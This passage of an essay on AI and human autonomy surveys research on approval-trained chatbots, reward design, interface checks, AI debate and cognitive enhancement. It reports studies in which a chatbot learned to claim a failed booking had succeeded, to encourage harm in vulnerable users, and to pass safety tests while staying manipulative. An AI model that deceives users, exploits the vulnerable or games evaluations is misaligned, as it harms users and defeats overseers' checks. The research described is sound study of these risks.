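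Much chatbot training still relies on short-term approval, with people comparing two responses within a single session and picking the better one. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for AI models that serve their users' well-being, says developers like these comparisons because they are cheap to collect and easy to train on. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls the resulting neglect of long-term effects "alignment myopia". Training assistants on months of conversation with the same person would make the nurse's problem more likely.

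In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training on user approval. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid harmful answers, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining.

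In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. This second setting is a short version of the nurse's case, since the chatbot earned later approval by changing what the person did.

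The chatbot also learned to treat vulnerable users differently. In therapy-style conversations, these simulated users rewarded it for encouraging things like drug use, while others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them.

Attempts to fix this worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

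The researchers wrote gullibility into the simulated users' backgrounds, so the experiment shows what this training can produce, not how often it does so in practice. But a few such users would be enough to cause the problem, and Sharma and colleagues' finding that potentially harmful conversations received above-average ratings suggests that such users exist.

### Taking the user's changes out of the reward

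One remedy is to stop rewarding a system for what it gains by changing the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence, as a person's political beliefs are. A developer who rewarded the "right" beliefs would be dictating them, so the paper proposes removing the system's incentive to influence those beliefs at all.

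Users may approve of advice because it is good, or because it has changed their preferences so that they now like it. Ordinary training rewards the total effect, *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ), where *a* is the assistant's action and *Z*ₐ stands for the user's resulting preferences. A path-specific objective rewards *U*(*a*, *Z*₀), where *Z*₀ stands for the preferences the user would have had if the assistant had taken a trustworthy default action.

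In the nurse's case, this means scoring all ten conversations by the ratings she would have given if she had not changed. If she would have given empty reassurance a 4, the manipulative approach scores 2 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 38, compared with 60 for accurate advice, so the assistant no longer gains anything by lowering her standards.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route and earns 1. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the second agent takes the short route.

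Farquhar and colleagues often want a system to be free to respond to changes it has no incentive to cause, but this is less reassuring when the change is in a person's judgement. An assistant trained this way would have no incentive to make a nurse gullible, but if she became gullible after a bereavement, or through ordinary use of the assistant, flattering her could still increase its reward.

A second experiment showed that a system can still influence users without an incentive to do so. In a simulated news service, users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed this change without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat. The method therefore protects people only if side effects are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability,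 suggest that political beliefs may have it, and admit that it seems hard to prove. The writing-assistant experiment, in which people took on the assistant's bias mostly without noticing, gives reason to doubt that political beliefs are stable.

The method also needs an estimate of what the nurse would have come to value without the assistant. Researchers can calculate this in a simulation, but they can't observe it for a real nurse. Someone must also decide which parts of a person count as delicate, because an AI tutor would have no incentive to teach if all beliefs did.

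### Which version of the user should judge

A developer could accept that AI systems change people, rather than trying to prevent influence, and decide whose approval should count. Carroll and colleagues study this choice mathematically. In their model, an AI agent's reward depends on the person's state of mind, which the agent can alter, whereas the usual model determines the reward by a fixed rule.

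Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them once he believed them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. The total after three exposures is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they happen will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should follow, and find a flaw in each.

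| Whose judgement counts | Appeal | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards converting Bob |
| The user at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Rewards any influence that leaves the user pleased |
| The user at the start | Later changes of mind earn nothing | Can block good changes of mind |
| The user as they would have developed without AI | Leaves room for natural change | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
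| The user at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Rules out manipulation | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The user now, with the future ignored | Removes the gain from later approval | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| An ideal version of the user | Can correct for bias | Somebody must decide what is ideal |
| Every version the user could become | No version of the user is worse off | Often permits only doing nothing |

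Judging an assistant by the preferences its user had at the start can make the user miserable, even though it sounds like the safest standard. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he was living it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

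The most promising rule for protecting autonomy is that an assistant may act only in ways that every version of the user would rate at least as highly as having no assistant. Bob's two versions disagree completely, so the system may neither show him conspiracy theories nor do anything else about them. The nurse's earlier and later selves would probably both welcome an accurate answer about pension rules, though her earlier self would object to a year of steering. The rule would permit much of what people ask chatbots for, but it would forbid some influence that most people would approve of.

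We can't settle mathematically which kinds of influence are desirable. Suppose Bob starts out hating exercise and comes to love it because somebody pushed him. Most people would be glad of the push, yet the numbers could be identical to those in a case where the influence looks undesirable. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same structure can make the influence look desirable.

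Later work has mostly restated this problem or shifted it to another question. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in a person's moral preferences, and argues that developers can't tell which kind a change is without understanding what caused it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. They want AI systems to keep changes in all of these coherent, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. This describes the goal better, but a year with a persuasive assistant can alter how the person reflects.

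*MONA* (2025) describes a practical training method that rewards each step only for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The nurse's later ratings could then not make up for the two conversations that annoyed her, unless the overseer approved of lowering her standards. The method is meant to stop systems from exploiting flaws in their rewards over many steps. The paper acknowledges that exploitation within a single step remains possible, which for a chatbot would include flattery. The method also gives a great deal of power to the overseer, whose view of what is good for the nurse replaces her own.

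### What developers promise

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave and, as Sharma and colleagues note, generate training examples from those rules. Under the constitution Anthropic released in January 2026, its Claude models should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should encourage independent thinking. The constitution allows for people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but a pupil who wants to learn algebra would not endorse having the chatbot do the work.

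OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids the company's models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. This would cover the councillor's brief if the assistant had omitted the survey in order to favour closure, but not if its search had accidentally missed the survey.

These rules are sensible and forbid much that the law allows. Anthropic's test for reliance resembles Christman's test for authenticity, so it has the same weakness. The nurse is glad she changed her mind and would probably endorse her reliance on the assistant. OpenAI's rule avoids this problem because it concerns what the model does, not how the user feels about it afterwards.

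A written rule has no effect unless training makes the model follow it, and that is hard to check. When Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's own preference model, it did little to discourage disempowering answers. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that standard tests can miss manipulation, especially if it is aimed at a small group. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and a tester simulates fifty users at random, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) that none will be vulnerable. Testers therefore need to deliberately simulate lonely, gullible and dependent users.

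Some researchers have begun to include the user's autonomy in the score used to choose a chatbot's replies. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes an emotional support chatbot whose score rises when it is helpful or supports the user's autonomy, and falls when it encourages dependence or pressures the user. The chatbot scored 0.25 higher than a version with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.07 higher than versions trained on preferences. But the researchers measured success with the same kind of score they used to choose replies, and only a pilot study compared that score with human judgements.

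### Making people think before they accept

Even a well-trained assistant makes mistakes, so developers can also design the interface to make users check its work. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. They borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation, where checklists and a required pause before a diagnosis interrupt quick judgements.

The simplest measure is to ask users for their own answer before showing them the AI system's, so that any disagreement is visible. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues of people learning to program with AI. The most effective of the techniques compared made learners reason through a problem step by step before they saw the full code. But answering first takes time, and it is impractical when the user knows nothing about the question.

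AI systems can also require users to give reasons for accepting or rejecting advice. Ghosh and colleagues report that explanations from the system itself often fail to reduce overreliance and can make it worse, because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, measures that forced people to question the advice reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the measures that worked best.

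Systems can also express uncertainty, which would supply some of the warning signals that Buijsman and colleagues find missing. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When its answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. This works only if the system expresses more uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong, because people would learn to ignore hedging that appeared in every answer.

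Ghosh and colleagues compared two forcing measures in an experiment with 214 people in the UK and the US. Participants reviewed five pieces of AI writing, including an analysis of product reviews and a tidied set of council minutes. Each piece came with the AI system's plan for the task. In three of the five plans, the researchers had planted a fault, such as a missing step, that carried over into the writing.

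Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked a button to continue.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked a button. Reported overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who did both exercises rated them as more mentally demanding than people who only looked for assumptions did. Doing both exercises did not reduce overreliance significantly, although people who did both found the exercises more helpful than people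 who did only one.

A second analysis, in the paper's appendix, appears to contradict these results. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it puts accuracy at 33 per cent for people who looked for assumptions and 52 per cent for those who only clicked a button. The most likely explanation is that the researchers accidentally coded wrong verdicts as right ones, since the same analysis shows people doing better on the faulty pieces, while the raw results show them doing worse. If so, looking for assumptions cut wrong verdicts from 52 to 33 per cent, a large benefit. Until the researchers clear this up, the study is only weak evidence that looking for assumptions helps, though it does show that a thoughtful-sounding prompt can fail to help at all.

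Interviews with 12 other people suggest why looking for assumptions might work. One of them noticed that the AI system's plan implicitly favoured one group's perspective over another's, though nothing in the task required this. A councillor who had to name the assumptions behind a brief on closing a library might have asked whose views the brief left out.

Users' opinions are a poor guide to which measures to adopt, since people may prefer prompts that don't help and dislike ones that do. Relying on user ratings already causes problems in training, and a developer who used them to choose measures would repeat that mistake.

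### Advisers who disagree

A second AI system that argues the other side could also help users check an answer. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose AI "devil's advocates" that present users with organised disagreement instead of a single polished answer. They point out that when developers combine several AI systems today, the systems usually settle their differences out of the user's sight and deliver one summary. They stress that the systems must really differ, but they do not test their proposal on users.

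AI safety researchers have tested a similar arrangement, called debate, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they had not read, while two AI systems that had read it argued for opposite answers. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Judges were more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill gives more help to the side with the better case.

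This is some of the most encouraging evidence that people can judge between AI systems more capable than they are. But the conditions were favourable, because every question had a correct answer and the judges could see which of the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker AI models as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. But when the judge already had all the information, debate was not reliably better than having the judge answer alone.

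Debate would probably have helped the councillor, because he lacked information and an AI system arguing for the library would have had good reason to mention the survey. Debate would help the nurse less, because no text settles how much pay should matter to her, and the debate could become a contest to exploit her weaknesses. Even so, an opposing system could point out that the other adviser kept returning to money.

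Two advisers also produce twice as much to read. An AI system can make 37 checkable claims in 15 minutes, and a user who has to weigh 74 may side with whichever adviser sounds more confident. Limits on length, which removed the AI systems' advantage over coached debaters, would help here too, as would requiring each adviser to begin with the strongest point against its own position.

### Objections

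People may not want any of this. Many use AI systems so that they don't have to decide, and forcing an adult to justify every accepted suggestion would be patronising. A good response is to let users choose when the system slows them down. Someone might want instant answers about spelling but a compulsory pause before sending an angry message.

Letting users choose still leaves the question of which choice should count when they change their minds. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order a burger. If the assistant always obeys the latest instruction, her earlier request has no effect, but if it never does, she can't change her mind. A workable compromise is to let people change such settings at any time but delay the change by a day, so that Alice could still abandon the diet but couldn't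 order the burger immediately.

The commercial objection is more serious. According to *Position*, usage-based pricing and customer-retention targets encourage developers to favour quick, smooth conversations over ones that involve discomfort or disagreement. Assistants that learn a person's tastes and weaknesses could also steer those tastes in profitable directions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", because the system's aims end up looking like the user's wishes.

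Some commercial pressure favors leaving judgment with users, since a company that loses its users' trust may lose the users. Clickbait can be bad business for this reason. However, trust protects people only from harm they notice, and people who rely too heavily on an AI system may be satisfied with it. Business customers also exert pressure, because a hospital or a bank can lose money when its staff approve an AI system's mistakes. Companies might be more willing to add steps that slow users down if their competitors had to add them too, which is a reason for legal duties.

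The deepest objection is that any system designed to protect autonomy relies on a definition of autonomy chosen by its developer. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes to measure whether an AI agent preserves its user's control by checking whether it offers alternatives, asks for confirmation before consequential actions, accepts refusals and lets users adjust how independently it acts. It also measures how much control users feel they have, and the nurse's assistant might score very well on that. A developer who followed Christman's definition of autonomy would still worry about the nurse, while one who followed Frankfurt's would not. Even if Koralus is right that an assistant should guide people through questions, its developer still has to decide which questions are fair.

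Bye and Kuhlmann argue that regulators have not earned the authority to overrule people's interpretations of their own lives, and this applies at least as well to companies. But many protections don't require a company to overrule anyone. Whichever theory of autonomy is right, an assistant can disclose who pays for its recommendations, list what a summary leaves out, and make it easy for users to take their records elsewhere.

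The theories give different answers when someone's values change. In these cases, the assistant can supply evidence and leave the judgment to the user. It could show the nurse how often their conversations had turned to money since January, alongside what she wrote in the first week about why she stayed on her ward. She might still decide that pay matters more. She could also choose at the start to have the assistant send the same summary to a colleague she trusts, so that the change isn't judged only by her new values.

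## Biological enhancement of human thinking

Unlike laws and better-designed assistants, cognitive enhancement would raise people's own abilities, so that a nurse or a councillor, for example, could see for themselves what an AI adviser was doing. Stimulant drugs already improve adults' thinking slightly, and companies now sell parents genetic screening of embryos for predicted intelligence.

*Autonomy and Enhancement* (Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) argues that better reasoning generally makes people more autonomous. It finds that the main theories of autonomy all give a role to drawing valid conclusions, understanding the facts and analysing critically. Even Frankfurt's theory, which is about desires, requires these abilities, because an unwilling addict has to notice the conflict between craving and wanting to quit before doing anything about it. The paper adds that brainwashing,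 manipulation and deception, the standard examples of lost autonomy, all work by interfering with reasoning. People who reason better should therefore be harder to mislead.

Better reasoning could backfire if someone deliberates endlessly or builds a more elaborate system on false beliefs. Schaefer and colleagues accept that this will sometimes happen, but point out that the same worry would count against education.

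A harder objection is that autonomy may need only enough reasoning ability, and most adults may already have it. Schaefer and colleagues reply that, if so, few acts of deception would reduce anyone's autonomy, which is implausible. But someone with plenty of general ability can still be misled about one matter, as a brilliant councillor would be by a brief that left out a relevant survey. A better reply is that how much ability is enough depends on the adviser. A person who can weigh everything a neighbour tells them may be unable to weigh what an AI system tells them. Extra ability would then be useful, to an extent that depends on how much the available methods add.

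### Drugs and brain stimulation

Healthy people who want to concentrate better mostly use prescription stimulants, such as methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), and modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders. Survey estimates of the share of healthy people who use enhancers range from 2 to 46 per cent (Prince, 2026, *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy*).

In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues published meta-analyses of experiments that gave healthy adults a single dose of a stimulant (methylphenidate, modafinil or dextroamphetamine). Methylphenidate improved performance on cognitive tests by 0.21 standard deviations overall, enough to move an average person to about the 58th percentile. Its largest effects, a little over 0.4 standard deviations, were on recall and sustained attention. Modafinil's overall effect was 0.12 standard deviations, and dextroamphetamine had no reliable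 effect.

Weighing reasons takes more than remembering a list and staying alert. A 2023 experiment by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues tested something closer to it by asking 40 volunteers to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. On each of the three stimulants tested, people spent longer and tried more combinations than on a placebo, but they chose their moves less well and packed slightly less valuable bags. Some of the best performers on the placebo fell below average on the drugs. This small study of one kind of problem suggests that stimulants make people try harder without making them think better. They could help someone who skips checking because of tiredness, but would do less for someone who doesn't realize there is anything to check.

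Brain stimulation sends a weak electric current through the scalp. A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues found that a single session of direct current had no reliable effect on healthy adults' cognition. A 2023 meta-analysis by Shrey Grover and colleagues of about a hundred studies found that alternating current, which researchers tune to the brain's own rhythms, modestly improved cognition in both healthy people and patients. *AI as IA* describes the milder forms of stimulation as fairly safe, though researchers know little about long-term use.

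### How much embryo selection can add

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually have several embryos and can choose which to implant. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each very slightly. A polygenic score adds up the effects of the variants an embryo carries to predict a trait. The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score, compared with choosing at random, is

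*gain* = *E*(*n*) × 15 × √(*r*²/2).

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and *E*(*n*) is the average highest value among *n* random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *r*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves that share because the scores of embryos with the same parents have only half the variance of unrelated people's scores.

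| Share of variation explained | Gain with five embryos | Gain with ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 12 per cent | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 19 per cent | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 33 per cent | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 50 per cent | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The bottom row matches the best-known estimate, from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), that picking the best of ten embryos adds 11.5 points on average (table reproduced by the blog Interweave Consulting, 2016). No existing score explains close to half the variation. The best ones explained about 5 per cent in 2019, when *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with five embryos, the typical yield of an IVF cycle, and 3 with ten.

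Increasing the number of embryos from ten to a thousand only about doubles the gain from selection, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. A better polygenic score helps more, but quadrupling the share of variance it explains also only doubles the gain.

Polygenic scores have improved a good deal since 2019. King's College London's *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores* reports that they explain about 12 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability by early adulthood. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* explains that part of this predictive power doesn't help in choosing embryos, because scores can pick up differences between families that siblings share, such as having richer parents who pass on both their genes and their money. A critic's simulation in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science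 facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the gain from selecting among ten embryos at about 6 IQ points, less than the 8 points by which one person's results typically differ between two tests a month apart.

### What companies sell

In September 2026 the New York company Nucleus Genomics announced that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) points out that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Few parents would otherwise have chosen the worst embryo, and according to the company's own document, the gain over an average embryo is about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

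These figures agree with the formula if the score explains 19 per cent of the variation between siblings, as Nucleus says it does. The company reached 19 per cent by adjusting for the unreliability of its test, a set of 13 questions that people answer in two minutes. The adjustment is legitimate in principle, because parents care about ability and not about luck on one short test, but any error in it would affect the promised gain. Nucleus also says the score captures 62 per cent of what common genetic variants could explain, which implies a limit of about 31 per cent. That is close to the 33 per cent in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, so even a perfect score based on common variants would add only about 9 points with ten embryos.

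An average gain of 7 points is a poor guide to how any one child will turn out. In Karavani and colleagues' data from large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, and that score explained more of the variation in height than Nucleus's score explains in intelligence. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, as they usually do, a randomly chosen sibling would still have a higher IQ than the selected child roughly three times in ten. The US advertising industry's watchdog therefore had good reason to recommend, a week before the launch, that Nucleus stop implying it can identify the most intelligent embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

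Herasight also screens embryos for health risks, height, longevity and IQ (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). One Nucleus customer, who wanted a healthy child and wasn't choosing for looks, told CBS News that she had paid about $10,000 (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening is unproven and that doctors should not use it on patients yet.

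### Gene editing and the twenty-year wait

Gene editing could in principle go further than embryo selection, which can only choose among the gene combinations that two parents produce. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited a single gene in the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later jailed him. The strongest common variants for intelligence each shift scores by perhaps a third of an IQ point, so matching a 7-point gain would take more than twenty accurate edits, and researchers often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants has the effect. Newer techniques such as prime editing are more precise, but Prince finds no evidence so far that gene modification can raise human cognition, since most successes come from animals.

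Even a perfect genetic method would work slowly. A child whose parents choose an embryo today will not be an adult for about twenty years, while ChatGPT is only four years old. Genetic selection therefore cannot help anyone who has to decide now how far to trust a chatbot. It would also reach few people. About one birth in forty in the United States involves IVF, so even if every child born through IVF gained the full 7 points, their generation's average would rise by less than a fifth of a point.

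### Are cleverer people harder to sway?

Schaefer and colleagues support their claim with studies of conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had done so. Follow-up studies found that more intelligent people resisted this pressure much better, including when the group's view was about values. In a review of research on influence, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood suggested that intelligent people know more and can "reject all but the most cogent messages". This ability is better than stubbornness, because a person in control of their thinking should still change their mind for a good reason. Schaefer and colleagues knew of no similar studies on deception.

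There is little evidence on whether intelligence protects people from being misled by AI. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who scored high on a short reasoning test were somewhat less likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers. No published experiment seems to have tested whether intelligence also protects people against a system that is trying to persuade them.

Other research is less encouraging. A 2013 review by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak found that intelligence has little to do with myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports what one already believes. Intelligent people are better at finding arguments, but not much more willing to look for arguments against their own views. This matters a great deal when people use chatbots, which often confirm what the user already suspects.

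Even if intelligence and resistance to bad arguments are strongly linked, enhancement would raise resistance only a little. Suppose they correlate at 0.5 and the correlation is entirely causal. A 7-point IQ gain, just under half a standard deviation, would then raise resistance by about a quarter of a standard deviation, moving an average person to about the 59th percentile. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments out-argued world champion debaters, whose advantage over the average person in handling arguments is surely much larger than that. So no method of biological enhancement now available can make people match AI systems.

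Enhancement would mainly improve competence, one of the five conditions for control over one's thinking. It might help people resist manipulation a little by leaving fewer weaknesses to exploit. It might also help a little with authenticity, if it made the nurse quicker to notice that the conversation kept returning to money. The other two conditions concern a person's surroundings. A cleverer doctor could still lose a licence for overruling NarxCare, and a cleverer councillor could still have only one source. Prince cites the philosopher Jonathan Lewis's argument that improving cognitive capacities does not necessarily improve autonomy, because oppression and upbringing can also undermine it.

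### Pressure, identity and inequality

Enhancement might make some of the conditions worse. If many students take stimulants, a student who would rather not may take them just to keep up. *AI as IA* discusses similar pressure that employers, schools and armies might put on people to wear brain-monitoring headsets. The right to refuse alteration, which is half of cognitive liberty, would offer little protection to someone who would lose their job for refusing a pill.

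Prince goes further and asks whether the wish for enhancement is authentic. She argues that schools and employers rank people by a narrow kind of intelligence, shaped by racist and patriarchal norms, and that those who fall short suffer badly for it. People then come to value superior intelligence because of this pressure and not because it is good for them. The argument explains a lot about companies that advertise IQ to anxious parents. But similar pressure makes people want an education, and few would call that desire inauthentic. The argument is strongest against enhancement that only helps people get ahead of others. It is weakest against enhancement that helps someone check what a chatbot tells them, which would be useful even if everyone else had it too.

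Worries about changes to identity apply mainly to large enhancements. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate improvements but argues that pushing abilities far beyond human limits would cut people off from their past and from much that they value. A 7-point gain is far smaller than the enhancements he warns against.

Smaller changes can still raise a version of the nurse's problem. *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* considers Kelly, who approves of being enhanced only after the enhancement has changed how Kelly thinks. Some philosophers doubt such approval because they think a person whose brain has been altered to make them morally better has lost the "freedom to fall", a real opportunity to do wrong. The paper finds this unconvincing. A more basic problem is that the alteration may have produced the approval. Drugs are easier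 to defend than lasting changes because someone who asked for a drug approved of it beforehand and can usually stop taking it and reconsider.

Unequal access to enhancement matters for autonomy as well as fairness. People who reason better can often persuade better, so if only the rich enhanced themselves, others might face more skilful influence without being better able to resist it. Unequal access is likely because testing adds to the cost of IVF. Nucleus also tested its score on siblings of European ancestry, and polygenic scores usually predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people used to build them. However, the gains are so small that access to persuasive AI is likely to have more effect on people's power to influence others.

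### Choosing for a child

Embryo selection differs from enhancement drugs for adults because the embryo can't refuse. *Enhancement, Autonomy, and the Limits of Beneficence* warns that choosing another person's traits, even for their benefit, risks crossing the moral boundary between persons. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas feared that parents' choices carry expectations that stifle a child's freedom to develop in their own way. *Brain stimulation for treatment and enhancement in children* contrasts this fear with Nick Bostrom's reply that being healthier, cleverer or more self-controlled tends to open more paths in life than it closes.

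With embryo selection, it is also difficult to say that the parents wronged their child by choosing the embryo they did, because the child would never have existed if they had chosen a different one. Schaefer and colleagues therefore concentrate on editing, where the same child could have had different traits.

They also answer the ethicist Dena Davis, who argues that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents shouldn't close off important options before the child can choose. They reply that better reasoning mainly closes off options that are hardly worth keeping, such as fitting happily into a manipulative community. Davis also has the more practical worry that parents who pay for an athlete may not tolerate a child who hates sport, and that parents who pay for intelligence may have a particular career in mind.

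Schaefer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that parents who want a child able to think independently would also have a fixed plan for that child's life. This is plausible, but the companies are selling IQ, and parents who buy it may want good exam results. Children of average intelligence could have a hard time if their parents believe they selected a clever child, and there will be many such children because actual gains vary widely around the expected gain. Honest advertising would reduce this harm more than a more accurate score would.

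The philosopher Michael Sandel worries that enhancement would give people too much control and greatly expand their responsibility for things that used to be a matter of luck. Gordon (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion*, concludes that this is not a good reason to resist cognitive enhancement.

### Enhanced researchers and AI alignment

Some people want to enhance a few researchers, rather than everyone, in the hope that they could solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people. The best-known statement of this view is *Why would making humans smarter help?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. MIRI's interest predates the book. Carl Shulman was a research fellow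 there when he co-wrote the embryo paper, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable but that human researchers aren't good enough at telling a real solution from one that merely seems right. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who were often sure they were close to making gold. In most sciences, failed experiments correct such mistakes, but one about an AI far more capable than people might kill everyone before anybody could correct it. They don't think asking AI systems to solve the problem would help, because a system clever enough to solve it would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.

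People slightly more able than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop believing in ideas that won't work. They would also share other people's basic motives, which AI systems may not. Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't experts in biotechnology, are very uncertain whether the plan would work, and want it to be one of several plans.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider stopping frontier AI development more urgent than enhancement and insist that it must come first, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against companies building ever more capable systems. People who dislike enhancement can still support the shutdown.

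Yudkowsky and Soares call it reasonable to fear that a group of geniuses in charge of such a powerful technology would seize power for themselves. They think the problem is manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic to begin with, if enhancement proceeds slowly, and if the researchers work in an institution with well-designed incentives. They also argue that enhanced humans would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, so others could understand them far better than they could understand an AI system. The comparison is fair, but people with ordinary brains and emotions have often seized power. Someone clever enough could also easily fake altruism, so most of the protection would have to come from the institution.

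Embryo selection could not produce researchers abler than anyone who has ever lived. If selection shifted the whole IQ bell curve up by 7 points, people with IQs above 145 would be about four times as common among selected children. Shulman and Bostrom thought that selection alone would have only limited effects, but that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could greatly amplify them. Scientists could then select over several generations of embryos in a laboratory without waiting for each to grow up. Mice have been bred from such eggs, but no child has been born this way. The children of the final generation would still need about twenty years to grow up.

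If the plan worked, most people would still rely on minds that reason better than theirs. They could judge the enhanced researchers by their track record but probably couldn't check their solution to alignment. An aligned system might also resemble the honest assistant that people gradually stop questioning, so its users would still need safeguards for their own judgment.

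## Brain–computer interfaces and the proposal to merge with AI

Even a successful enhancement programme would leave people and AI systems as separate minds, with AI probably still far ahead. Some of the people who build AI propose removing this separation by using brain–computer interfaces to connect each person to an AI so closely that the two would think and act as one. People would then not need to match AI on their own, because they would have its abilities.

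### Who proposes it

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made an early case for merging with AI in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and search engines "decide what we think". It could go further through electrodes in the brain or through everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", since two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. Without a merge, he thought, humans might only be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. In his later post *The Gentle Singularity*, he expects many people to live much as they do now while some choose to "plug in".

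In 2016, Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. He said in an interview the following year that with a close enough link, AI "wouldn't be 'other'—it would be you". Sequoia Capital's *Neuralink*, an investor's profile of the company, gives a more modest mission, to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs today and unlock human potential tomorrow".

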